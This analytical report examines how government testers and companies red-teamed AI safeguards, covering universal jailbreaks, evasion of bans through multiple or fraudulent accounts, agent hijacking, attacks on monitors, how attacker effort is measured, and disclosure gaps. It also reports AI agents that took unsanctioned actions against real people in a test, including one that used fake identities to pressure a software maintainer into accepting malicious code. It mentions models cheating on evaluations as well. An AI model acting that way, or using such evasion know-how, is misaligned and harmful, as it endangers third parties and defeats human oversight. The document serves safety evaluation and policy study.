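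At least one banned user got past OpenAI's measures. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the account of a person who went on to commit a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The German broadcaster DW reported eight deaths. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had a system for spotting repeat violators but discovered the person's second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. She promised to strengthen the system. The case shows that a ban may fail to keep out even a person whom reviewers have already examined, though one miss doesn't establish how often the system works. The case did not involve biology or, as far as the letter shows, a jailbreak.

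The largest published example is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reports that three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models. They gained access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

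A novice working alone doesn't have those resources. The companies also wanted help with coding and reasoning, which a biology classifier isn't meant to flag. Anthropic still caught them, partly because the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. A person who develops a jailbreak across a handful of accounts would leave much less evidence of coordination, but each account would still be flagged for dangerous biology. Using several accounts therefore weakens OpenAI's argument but doesn't defeat it. How much it weakens the argument depends on how often OpenAI can link the accounts, and OpenAI has published no figures on that.

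### Attacks from elsewhere

People who develop a jailbreak get flagged for their failed attempts. Someone who copies a finished one skips those failures, and if it evades every layer of safeguards, using it may produce few flags or none. Clymer and colleagues expect people with no interest in weapons to find and share jailbreaks after a release, including universal ones. Anthropic shared this worry and ranked public jailbreaks as its greatest danger.

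An attacker might also practise on another model that has weaker enforcement. UK AISI's seven universal attacks carried over from o3 to early versions of ChatGPT Agent, but this is only modest evidence that such practice would help, because the two products shared many safeguards. An outsider can practise getting past refusals on other models, but has no copy of OpenAI's monitor to practise on. They would probably still fail some attempts on OpenAI's own system before completing an attack, though fewer than they would without the practice.

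OpenAI's rapid remediation should work fairly well against jailbreaks that people post openly, and less well against those they trade privately. Speed matters less if making a weapon takes months. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk exceeded the chosen limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. They chose illustrative inputs, so the three months is not an estimate for any real product. They add that a one-month response time would be too slow if a jailbreak could enable large-scale harm within days.

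### Customers whose users are hard to identify

GPT-5 created a further difficulty because it was the first model that OpenAI both treated as High capability in biology and offered through the API. An attacker can use the model through another company's app, and the flags then go on that company's account.

OpenAI's end-user identifier is a reasonable response, but it is only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of its customers. If an app lets people sign up repeatedly with new email addresses, one attacker could get many identifiers. OpenAI also at first recommended the identifier only after repeated harmful requests, so an attacker could do some probing before OpenAI could tell the app's users apart.

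OpenAI has agreements with some API customers not to retain the model's replies. It still screens those replies for biological and chemical risk and can act on what it detects. This screening should catch individual dangerous answers, but reviewers presumably have less material for reconstructing misuse spread over a long period.

The argument from flags does not apply to the configuration gaps that UK AISI found, because using a gap, even repeatedly, does not trigger a flag.

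### What a finding by privileged testers shows

A jailbreak found with special access proves that the weakness exists, but not how soon an outsider would find it. The special access should count against some findings more than others.

The testers' special access hardly affects how seriously to take Anthropic's problem with ciphers, because members of the public had already used ciphers successfully in its February challenge. Access matters more for the fragmented requests that the testers tailored to Anthropic's defences, since these probably depended on knowing the design. The GPT-5 jailbreak is somewhere in between. UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning when it found a way past every layer, but FAR.AI also found a way around the monitoring through the API, though OpenAI said this made the answers much worse. Access matters little for CAISI's takeover of ChatGPT Agent, though the takeover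 did require unusual skill.

Special access can also make a failed attack more informative. If skilled testers with live scores, design documents and no fear of bans had searched for a long time and found nothing, their failure would be much better evidence of safety than the same result from people using the ordinary product. Clymer and colleagues want testers to have at least as much access and information as real attackers will have, so that the test errs on the side of caution.

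Even then, a small team can miss things that the public finds, because far more people have access to a released model than the institutes could employ, and they can share what they learn. They may also learn more about the defences over time, as when Anthropic published its newer classifier design in 2026. Outsiders could therefore know, in the year after a release, some of what only the government testers knew before it.

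## Whether the safeguards became harder to break

In the only 2025 verdict on the OpenAI work, UK AISI thought the collaboration had substantially strengthened the full moderation system, according to OpenAI. Towards the end of the collaboration, the testers needed sophisticated techniques and many flagged attempts to find a universal attack that got past the whole system.

This is probably true, but it is vague. OpenAI gives no hours, flag counts or success rates, and no results from the start of the work in May to compare with those at the end. A sophisticated technique can still take only an afternoon. The wording also implies that the testers were still finding universal attacks on the whole system near the end, so the claim is only that the system had become harder to break. The assessment reached the public through OpenAI, which benefits from it, though UK AISI would presumably have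 objected to a misleading summary.

### What would measure an improvement

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming. The developer should then list its safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is enough. The evidence can come from human attackers, fixed sets of test prompts or automated attacks, and outsiders should either gather it or check it.

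The first step matters a lot here because a safeguard can become much harder for a novice to break without becoming any harder for UK AISI to break. Regular reassessment matters because unchanged safeguards can still weaken as people discover new jailbreaks.

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduced the safety case by Clymer and colleagues in May 2025, proposes attacker effort as the main measure. Testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so a developer can measure them separately and combine the results to estimate how much they slow an attacker down together.

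The most convincing evidence that the 2025 work made the safeguards harder to break would have been a repeated test, although even its results could be misleading. The same team would attack the system before and after the repairs, with the same access and the same forbidden questions. It would record how many expert hours it needed to find a universal jailbreak, how many flags it raised along the way, and how much of the model's ability the jailbreak preserved.

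The time testers need to break safeguards can be a misleading measure of improvement because testers get faster with practice. If a team takes ten hours in both May and August but has become twice as fast, it would have needed twenty hours in August with its May skills, so the safeguards have improved even though the time hasn't changed. Patches can have the opposite effect and exaggerate the improvement. If the developer blocks the team's usual methods, the team will take longer next time, but a newcomer with different methods might need no more time than before the patch. Adding a second team that has never seen the system would help, although some of the difference in times would then come from differences between the testers.

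Another problem with averages is that they can leave out the people who gave up. The 50-hour mean from Anthropic's public challenge, for example, includes only the time of people who finished.

The number of flags depends on the monitor's sensitivity as well as on the attack. If OpenAI made its monitor more sensitive, the same search for a jailbreak would trigger more flags, and so would the work of legitimate biologists. More flags are useful if reviewers act on them, but they don't necessarily mean the jailbreak was harder to find. UK AISI's testers, unlike a careful attacker, also had little reason to avoid flags because bans were switched off.

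When the underlying model improves, jailbreaks can become more dangerous even if a smaller percentage of the model's ability survives them. Half the ability of a very strong model may be more useful than all the ability of a weak one. Testers should therefore report the absolute quality of the jailbroken answers as well as the percentage.

In a later risk report, Anthropic also uses a different kind of evidence, namely how available highly effective universal jailbreaks are and how it remedies them. This evidence fits the company's threat model well, but a search of public sources will miss jailbreaks that their discoverers keep private.

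### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known figures on attack effort come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compared two leading systems released six months apart, some time in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public universal jailbreak to the first system. For the second, an expert had to develop a new one, which took more than 7 hours. Both attacks got answers to requests about biological misuse. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the second.

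This is good evidence that the second system was harder to break. It is much weaker evidence that it was 40 times harder, the figure UK AISI gives, because there is only one time for each system and luck plays a large part in any search. As a rough model, suppose a search is equally likely to succeed in any given minute, however long it has already lasted. If two systems are equally strong, the chance that the second search takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is

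$$P\left(\frac{T_2}{T_1}\ge r\right)=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, so luck alone would produce a gap this large in about 2.3% of cases. The second system was therefore very likely stronger, but under the same model, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio is about 1.1 to 1,600. The model probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because real searches go through several stages and are likely to vary less, but "much longer" is still a safer summary than "40 times".

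The change from a public jailbreak to a new one may matter more than the ratio. Looking up a public jailbreak and trying it took roughly 10 minutes, and many people could do it. If no public jailbreak worked on the second system, an attacker had to find a new one or get it from someone who had. Anthropic built its ASL-3 protections largely to bring about this change.

The comparison measures whether the model complied with harmful requests. UK AISI warns that this may not indicate the real risk, because it leaves out whether the answers were accurate and whether a novice could use them. But UK AISI also says in the same report that its universal jailbreaks reliably produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

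UK AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that they came from the same developer. They could have come from two companies that put different amounts of work into safeguards, so the result doesn't show that one product improved. The UK government's announcement suggests that one did, by describing the result as an increase "between model generations" and "a roughly 40-fold improvement". UK AISI is more careful in its own summary, where it limits the increase to certain models and categories of harmful request.

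Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either figure applies to Claude or ChatGPT. But UK AISI credits the progress to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and one of OpenAI's training methods, and to companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. At least one of the two companies seems likely to have improved in the way the figures suggest.

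Despite this progress, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its research covered more than 30 frontier systems, but UK AISI doesn't say how many of those systems' safeguards it tested.

### Progress in one domain

The gains were concentrated in biology, so they would have done very little to hinder someone seeking other kinds of harmful help. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, put the time needed for a biological jailbreak at 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. This 30-fold gap is nearly as large as the one between the two systems in the Trends Report. UK AISI makes the same kind of comparison within a single model, so the gap probably reflects how much protection the developer gave each topic.

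UK AISI gives two reasons why safeguards are stronger against some kinds of misuse than others. A developer may build an extra monitor for only one kind, leaving the others with little beyond refusal training. Topics with few harmless uses are also easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Even within a well-defended topic, coverage was uneven, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

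The strength of safeguards also differed widely between companies. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to Davies. Users of open-weight models can switch off any separate monitor, and developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

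UK AISI found little sign that more capable models are better at resisting attacks. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2=0.097$). UK AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands an encoding that a weaker monitor can't read, as seems to have happened with Claude's early classifiers. So the improvements of 2025 would not carry over automatically to the next generation of models.

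Seven hours is still only about a day's work for one expert. UK AISI argues that such delays matter because strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can give society time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. The argument is reasonable, but hours of red-teaming are a poor guide to how long the delay will last. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find could spread in a day if its discoverer posts it, or stay unknown for a year.

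### Cyber safeguards in 2026

The timed UK AISI results from 2026 concern hacking and aren't directly comparable with the biological ones. Cyber safeguards have to allow a lot of legitimate security work that resembles an attack. The threat is also different, because OpenAI expects a serious attacker to need the model to work as an agent through dozens or hundreds of steps.

In May 2026, UK AISI's red team told a reporter how it had got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to provide hacking tips in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the same time for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, so both very likely describe the same test. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. GPT-5.5's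 system card had described its safeguards as OpenAI's "strongest set" to date. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after the test, but UK AISI could not verify the final fix, so the six-hour figure applies only to the safeguards before those updates.

The newspaper also watched the team use an automated attack to get an answer about a biological weapon from a chatbot the newspaper agreed not to name. It does not report how long that attack took, and the six-hour figure does not apply to it. The demonstration is evidence that at least one system's biological safeguards could still fail in 2026, but it does not show whether they had become harder to break.

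UK AISI later tested GPT-5.6, and the results, published on 9 July in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), were worse for OpenAI. UK AISI tested the system in several rounds, and OpenAI improved it in response to each set of findings. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often developing them within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public tests of offensive hacking. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, including finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

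This is strong evidence that GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards were weak against this team, but it is much less clear that they were no better than GPT-5.5's. UK AISI's testers had more practice by then and could see live feedback on how the classifiers labelled content, which OpenAI had not listed among the tools it provided in 2025. If safeguards improve while testers gain skill and information, the hours needed to break them can stay the same. OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier ones did. That could be true even though UK AISI kept getting through, because most harmful requests don't come from expert red-teamers. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter safeguards also hinder harmless users.

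OpenAI's own automated testing of GPT-5.6 shows the difference between fixing an attack and strengthening a system. The company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added further protections.

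That is a before-and-after test that also measures ability, but it covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about. UK AISI kept finding new jailbreaks after earlier ones had led to fixes, and the time needed to find the next one is the better measure of whether the whole system has become stronger.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, testers will probably need to report computing costs as well as the hours they spend, or give the total cost of an attack, as FAR.AI has done for Claude Fable 5.

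The evidence on biology in the GPT-5.6 card is better, but it comes from OpenAI's own tests. On deliberately difficult material, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biological content and 80.6% of high-risk cyber content. The two sets of material differ, but the gap fits UK AISI's finding that developers defend biology more heavily. The separate scores for OpenAI's two automatic checks in 2025 implied a combined figure of about 80% for biology. OpenAI used different test material each time, so the difference between that figure and 94.8% doesn't measure improvement.

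Monitoring became stronger, but the model's own refusals became slightly weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of prompts in the most severe biological category, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It was also much less likely to refuse harmless biology questions. The card describes UK AISI's jailbreak testing only for the cyber domain, so no UK AISI result shows whether the stronger monitoring made up for the weaker refusals.

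### The newest models

Anthropic's best evidence of improvement is still its own comparison of old and new classifiers, in which human attackers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries in the newer versions. Its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did about as well on cyber evaluations as the older Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored far higher. This is because Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber work and hand it to Opus 4.8. The result shows that the classifiers recognise ordinary hacking tasks, but it is little evidence of how long an attacker would need to get past them, because these evaluations measure ability and the people who write them have no reason to disguise their requests.

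In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the models, without their surrounding safeguards, on a fixed set of difficult jailbreak prompts. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of attacks that each model resisted.

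| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The test exaggerates the large jump in biology by making older models look worse than they are. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol was to be expected. Astra's high scores are more informative. Half the prompts came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra is less likely to have just learned to recognise the attacks. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several messages. Its refusal training almost certainly improved, but a fixed list of prompts can't show how long a person would need to find a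 new jailbreak.

SecureBio's tests support the claim for biology. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the gain came from greater caution, since the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. The tests measured whether the system refuses the right requests, not how much effort it takes to jailbreak it.

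Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra and received feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour while preserving the model's ability. This is an encouraging sign because private testers of GPT-5.6 had reported findings that OpenAI then had to fix, although OpenAI described its criteria differently for the two models. OpenAI's own searches, which had access to Astra's chain of thought and internal policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and was still testing those protections when it published the card.

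The card's safeguards section describes no jailbreak testing by UK AISI. That is a serious gap, because UK AISI had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round two months earlier, and a new test by the same team would have been the best available check on OpenAI's claim. UK AISI did publish a study of Astra that September, but it covered attacks that the model carried out in simulations without being asked.

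Later that month, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both of which it treats as High capability in biology and cybersecurity. Luna failed to resist about 26% of the high-risk biological attacks, compared with about 3% for Astra. OpenAI's other safeguards should stop many of the harmful answers that result. But attackers can choose which model to attack, so Astra's better training doesn't hinder someone who needs only Luna's abilities.

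## What each party published and what it kept back

Nearly everything the public knows about the 2025 tests comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. UK AISI and NIST each praised the work in a short notice that referred readers to the companies' posts. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' accounts of both the weaknesses and the fixes, and neither company published enough for anyone to check a fix.

### The documents and their dates

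Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) states that both institutes tested the model for dangerous abilities in weapons-related science, hacking and autonomous work before its release. It gives no results from these tests, but Anthropic promised both institutes a minimally redacted copy of its own report on the model's capabilities, so the institutes probably knew much more about Opus 4 than the public did.

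Those tests measured the model's capabilities, and Anthropic does not mention the classifiers when describing them. Anthropic's redacted safeguards report, published the same month, covers the classifiers, but in its summary the company refers only to "external partners". Details of the government testers' attacks on the classifiers became public only in September, four months after Opus 4's release.

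Anthropic's statements about Claude Opus 4.1 seem to conflict. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August, says the company ran no new pre-deployment evaluations with government partners for this release. In September, Anthropic wrote that both institutes had tested its classifiers before deployment on models including Opus 4.1. Both statements can be true if the August one covers only tests of the model's capabilities, which the next sentence in the addendum discusses. Anthropic probably meant this, but someone who read only the addendum would conclude that the institutes had tested nothing new.

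| Date in 2025 | Document | Author | What it contains about the government tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4 card | Anthropic | Both institutes tested capabilities; no results |
| May | Redacted ASL-3 safeguards report | Anthropic | "External partners" in the summary; general repair times |
| 17 July | ChatGPT Agent card | OpenAI | Seven universal attacks, all "patched" |
| August | Claude Opus 4.1 addendum | Anthropic | No new pre-release evaluations with government partners |
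| 7 August | GPT-5 card | OpenAI | A jailbreak past every layer, still open at launch |
| 12 September | Post on both institutes | Anthropic | Five examples of weaknesses |
| 12 September | Post on both institutes | OpenAI | The ChatGPT Agent takeover and more than a dozen biosecurity reports |
| 13 September | Short post | AI Security Institute | No findings; refers readers to the companies |
| 25 September | Short notice | NIST | No findings; refers readers to the companies |

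Both company posts are dated 12 September. UK AISI told people to read them in its notice of 13 September, and NIST was also sending readers to them on 25 September. Some later accounts put the posts in October. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a note from the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker gives the date as 6 October and places the posts after UK AISI's notice.

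### Who found what

Anthropic attributes all five weaknesses to "government red-teamers" or simply "testers". Anyone deciding how much to fund each institute therefore can't tell whether the much smaller American team did half the work or very little of it.

OpenAI credits CAISI with the takeover of ChatGPT Agent and UK AISI with the reports on biological misuse. But OpenAI had given both institutes prototypes of its biological safeguards, along with questions to try on them, and has published no CAISI findings about them. CAISI may have found nothing, found the same weaknesses as UK AISI, or reported others privately. The credit for the seven universal attacks is also slightly ambiguous. OpenAI writes that "they" identified the attacks, just after a sentence about UK AISI's extra access, and then praises UK AISI's investigations, so "they" most naturally means UK AISI.

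NIST attributes the security improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations, "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". This suggests a joint project led by CAISI. That may fairly describe the work on Claude, since UK AISI also mentions a successful collaboration with CAISI. But it fits the work on OpenAI's products poorly, because OpenAI describes two separate projects, and the larger one was UK AISI's.

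### What is missing

The public accounts leave out most of what a security specialist would want to know.

| Detail | Claude's classifiers | OpenAI's biological safeguards | ChatGPT Agent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Not separated | UK AISI | CAISI |
| Number of findings | Five examples, no total | Seven universal attacks; more than a dozen reports | Two software flaws, combined with a hijacking attack |
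| Severity rating | None | None | None |
| Testers' hours | None | None | None |
| Success rate | None | None | About 50% |
| Time to repair | None | None | One business day |
| Retest result | None | Only UK AISI's general verdict, as relayed by OpenAI | None |

Anthropic could have given severity ratings fairly easily. Its bug bounty pays more for jailbreaks that are more universal and higher quality, so the company already had a way to grade them.

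In its May report, Anthropic also set a deadline that outsiders could have used. It promised that its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, would act within 30 days of learning about a change that could materially weaken the report's arguments. The universal jailbreak that made Anthropic restructure its defences looks like such a change. But the promise may not have applied, because the jailbreak was private and Anthropic's list of things to monitor emphasises publicly available ones. Anthropic doesn't say whether it applied.

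OpenAI writes that it "triaged" more than a dozen reports from UK AISI, meaning that it assessed them and decided what to do. It says that "some" of the reports led to repairs and lists three kinds, but it does not say whether these repairs addressed every report.

OpenAI also doesn't say what "patched" means for the seven attacks. It could mean that OpenAI blocked the exact prompts the testers used, that it trained its monitor on variations of them, or that it removed the underlying weakness. Anthropic draws this distinction when it contrasts patching one exploit with restructuring its safeguards.

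The largest gap in the public record is whether OpenAI fixed the GPT-5 jailbreak that was still open at launch. OpenAI has not said publicly that it did, and neither institute's notice confirms a fix. UK AISI lists its red team's posts up to late September 2026, and none of the titles mentions GPT-5's biological safeguards.

### Reasons to withhold

There is a strong case for keeping the methods secret, even after a repair. Publishing the details of an ordinary software bug does little harm once the company has fixed it and its customers have updated. Publishing a repaired jailbreak is more dangerous because a variation may still work, and the same method may also work on another company's model or on an open-weight model that nobody can patch. Anthropic ranks public universal jailbreaks as its greatest danger, so it could hardly publish one that government experts had perfected.

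Secrecy may also keep companies willing to take part in the tests. They shared design documents and internal rules voluntarily, and would probably share less if the institutes could publish whatever they liked. The evidence for this is mixed. UK AISI's unfavourable results on GPT-5.5 became public in spring 2026, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-5.6, this time with live feedback from the classifiers. Anthropic refused to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which shows that a company can withdraw, but publicity may not have been the reason.

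The institutes saw much of Anthropic's internal documentation, though the public did not. OpenAI describes the published account of its safeguards as a summary of a fuller internal report, which its safety advisers used when they judged the protections sufficient for release.

These arguments don't cover everything the companies withheld, though. Anthropic says it redacted some material because it could help attackers, some because it is proprietary, and some because the analysis was still preliminary. Only the first kind of redaction protects the public. Companies are entitled to keep trade secrets, but that is a poor reason to omit how long a repair took.

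### What outsiders lose

The tested companies chose what to disclose. Anthropic describes five weaknesses as "examples" and gives no total, so the number found is unknown. The only repair time either company published is OpenAI's one business day for software flaws. OpenAI gave no repair time for the jailbreaks UK AISI found. It may have left out a much longer time because it would look bad, but the simpler explanation is that a jailbreak, unlike a software flaw, often has no clear moment of repair.

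The companies published some unflattering details. OpenAI admitted on launch day that a GPT-5 jailbreak was still unpatched, and Anthropic admitted that its early classifiers could be fooled by a false claim that a human had reviewed the content. Firms that cared only about appearances would have left these out. Their selection was probably somewhat favourable to them, but not grossly misleading.

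OpenAI's description of FAR.AI's work on GPT-5 gives a milder impression than FAR.AI's own account. UK AISI has not published an account of its attacks on the biological safeguards, so nobody can make the same comparison for those attacks.

AI Lab Watch complained about a similar problem with OpenAI's security controls. OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the controls its own framework requires for High capability, and the reviewer thought such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside" anyway. A claim that a jailbreak was "patched" is a little easier to check, because an outsider could in principle find the same jailbreak again. But failing to find it would prove little, and an outsider who did find it might lose their account.

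Press coverage doesn't make up for the lack of independent checks. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* treats the scores in the ChatGPT Agent card as results that "speak for themselves", though OpenAI ran the tests and wrote the card.

### Publishing numbers without methods

A company can disclose a lot about a jailbreak without explaining how it works. In the ChatGPT Agent card, OpenAI reports that FAR.AI spent 40 hours on its tests, but it describes UK AISI's seven attacks without saying how many hours UK AISI spent. Security is unlikely to be the reason. UK AISI may not have recorded its time, or may have preferred not to share it.

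For each serious finding, a useful public record would give the date the testers reported it, the hours they took to find it, the date of the repair and the result of a retest. It should also list the testers' special access, because a low number of hours could make a company's safeguards look unfairly weak if it had shown the testers its designs. These details wouldn't tell an attacker what to type, but an announcement that experts had broken a system in 20 minutes would encourage other people to try. Publishing the hours only after the repair would remove most of that risk.

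Of the unpublished items, the retest result is the most valuable and probably the safest to publish. One sentence from UK AISI confirming that the seven attacks no longer worked on the released product would have settled much of the doubt about the company's claim that they were "patched". Close variations might still have worked, but readers would have had the testers' word as well as the company's.

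UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 published the time needed to break two systems but withheld their names. In September, the companies had named the products but left out the times. Readers need both the names and the times to choose between products.

Software security has an established practice called coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets time to fix it, and either may then publish. On 2 September 2025, ten days before the company posts, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, wrote about adapting this practice to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought the new bug bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic could help in the way disclosure helps ordinary software. Professional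 Security, a trade magazine, adds that they suggested principles for running such programmes, based partly on UK AISI's tests of leading models.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting a vulnerability, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he knows the problem first-hand, though his organisation would also benefit from a better system.

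The government testers had a good private channel to both companies through frequent contact. But in 2025 they did not take the last step of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder also publishes an account.

Independent auditors with access to the testers' original reports could confirm whether and when a company had fixed each reported flaw, without publishing anything sensitive. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supports mandatory audits and incident reporting for the most capable systems in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He also praises Illinois for requiring independent verification of companies' key safety disclosures. He does not say whether audits should include such checks on repairs.

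### What the institutes have published since

Both institutes had published more detail before September 2025 than they did that month. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gave an overview of their joint tests and a snapshot of the findings in each domain, and pointed to a more detailed technical report. CAISI's hijacking study of January 2025 gave success rates against the same model. The short notices in September therefore departed from the institutes' normal practice, either by choice or as a condition of access.

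UK AISI soon resumed publishing about named models. In November 2025 it described its alignment evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI lists six more red-team posts from 2026, including one on models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations and one on its attacks against AI companies' internal monitors. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

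UK AISI's *Incident Report* is the most detailed of these publications. In July 2026, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. One agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm.

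UK AISI reports both how many runs each model had and how many included such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, or about 3%. Readers can't calculate a similar rate for the universal attacks of 2025, because the number of failed attempts is missing. UK AISI also admits that it left the agents with open internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, and sometimes set up the task wrongly.

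This was UK AISI's own accident, and it had to warn the outsiders affected. Neither reason to publish applies to a jailbreak. Most of its other posts also concern what models do unprompted, so they contain little that a weapon-maker could copy. The closest comparison is its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, credits UK AISI itself with what is very likely this result. UK AISI can therefore report that it has broken a product's safeguards without revealing the method, though it has not done so for the biological safeguards it attacked in 2025.

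CAISI has disclosed less. *Policy Pulse* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on 285 hacking challenges and put it about eight months behind the leading closed models. Anyone can download that model, so CAISI needed no permission to test it, and it had no partnership to protect. CAISI also helped run the public hijacking competition that produced success rates for named American models. But it does not appear to have published its own account of the ChatGPT Agent takeover or of its work on Claude's classifiers. By late 2026, the Associated Press found that CAISI had no current programme of published research.

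In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had recently expanded its partnership with CAISI from testing models' dangerous abilities to finding security flaws in OpenAI's products. According to Lehane, by July 2026 the government was testing models for hacking ability before it had finished writing the rules for those tests. Lehane wants Congress to strengthen CAISI and give federal experts the lead in testing the most advanced systems, but he does not discuss whether CAISI should publish its findings. The White House had not published its testing framework when CBS News reported on it, so it is unclear whether the framework requires or even allows CAISI to publish its results.
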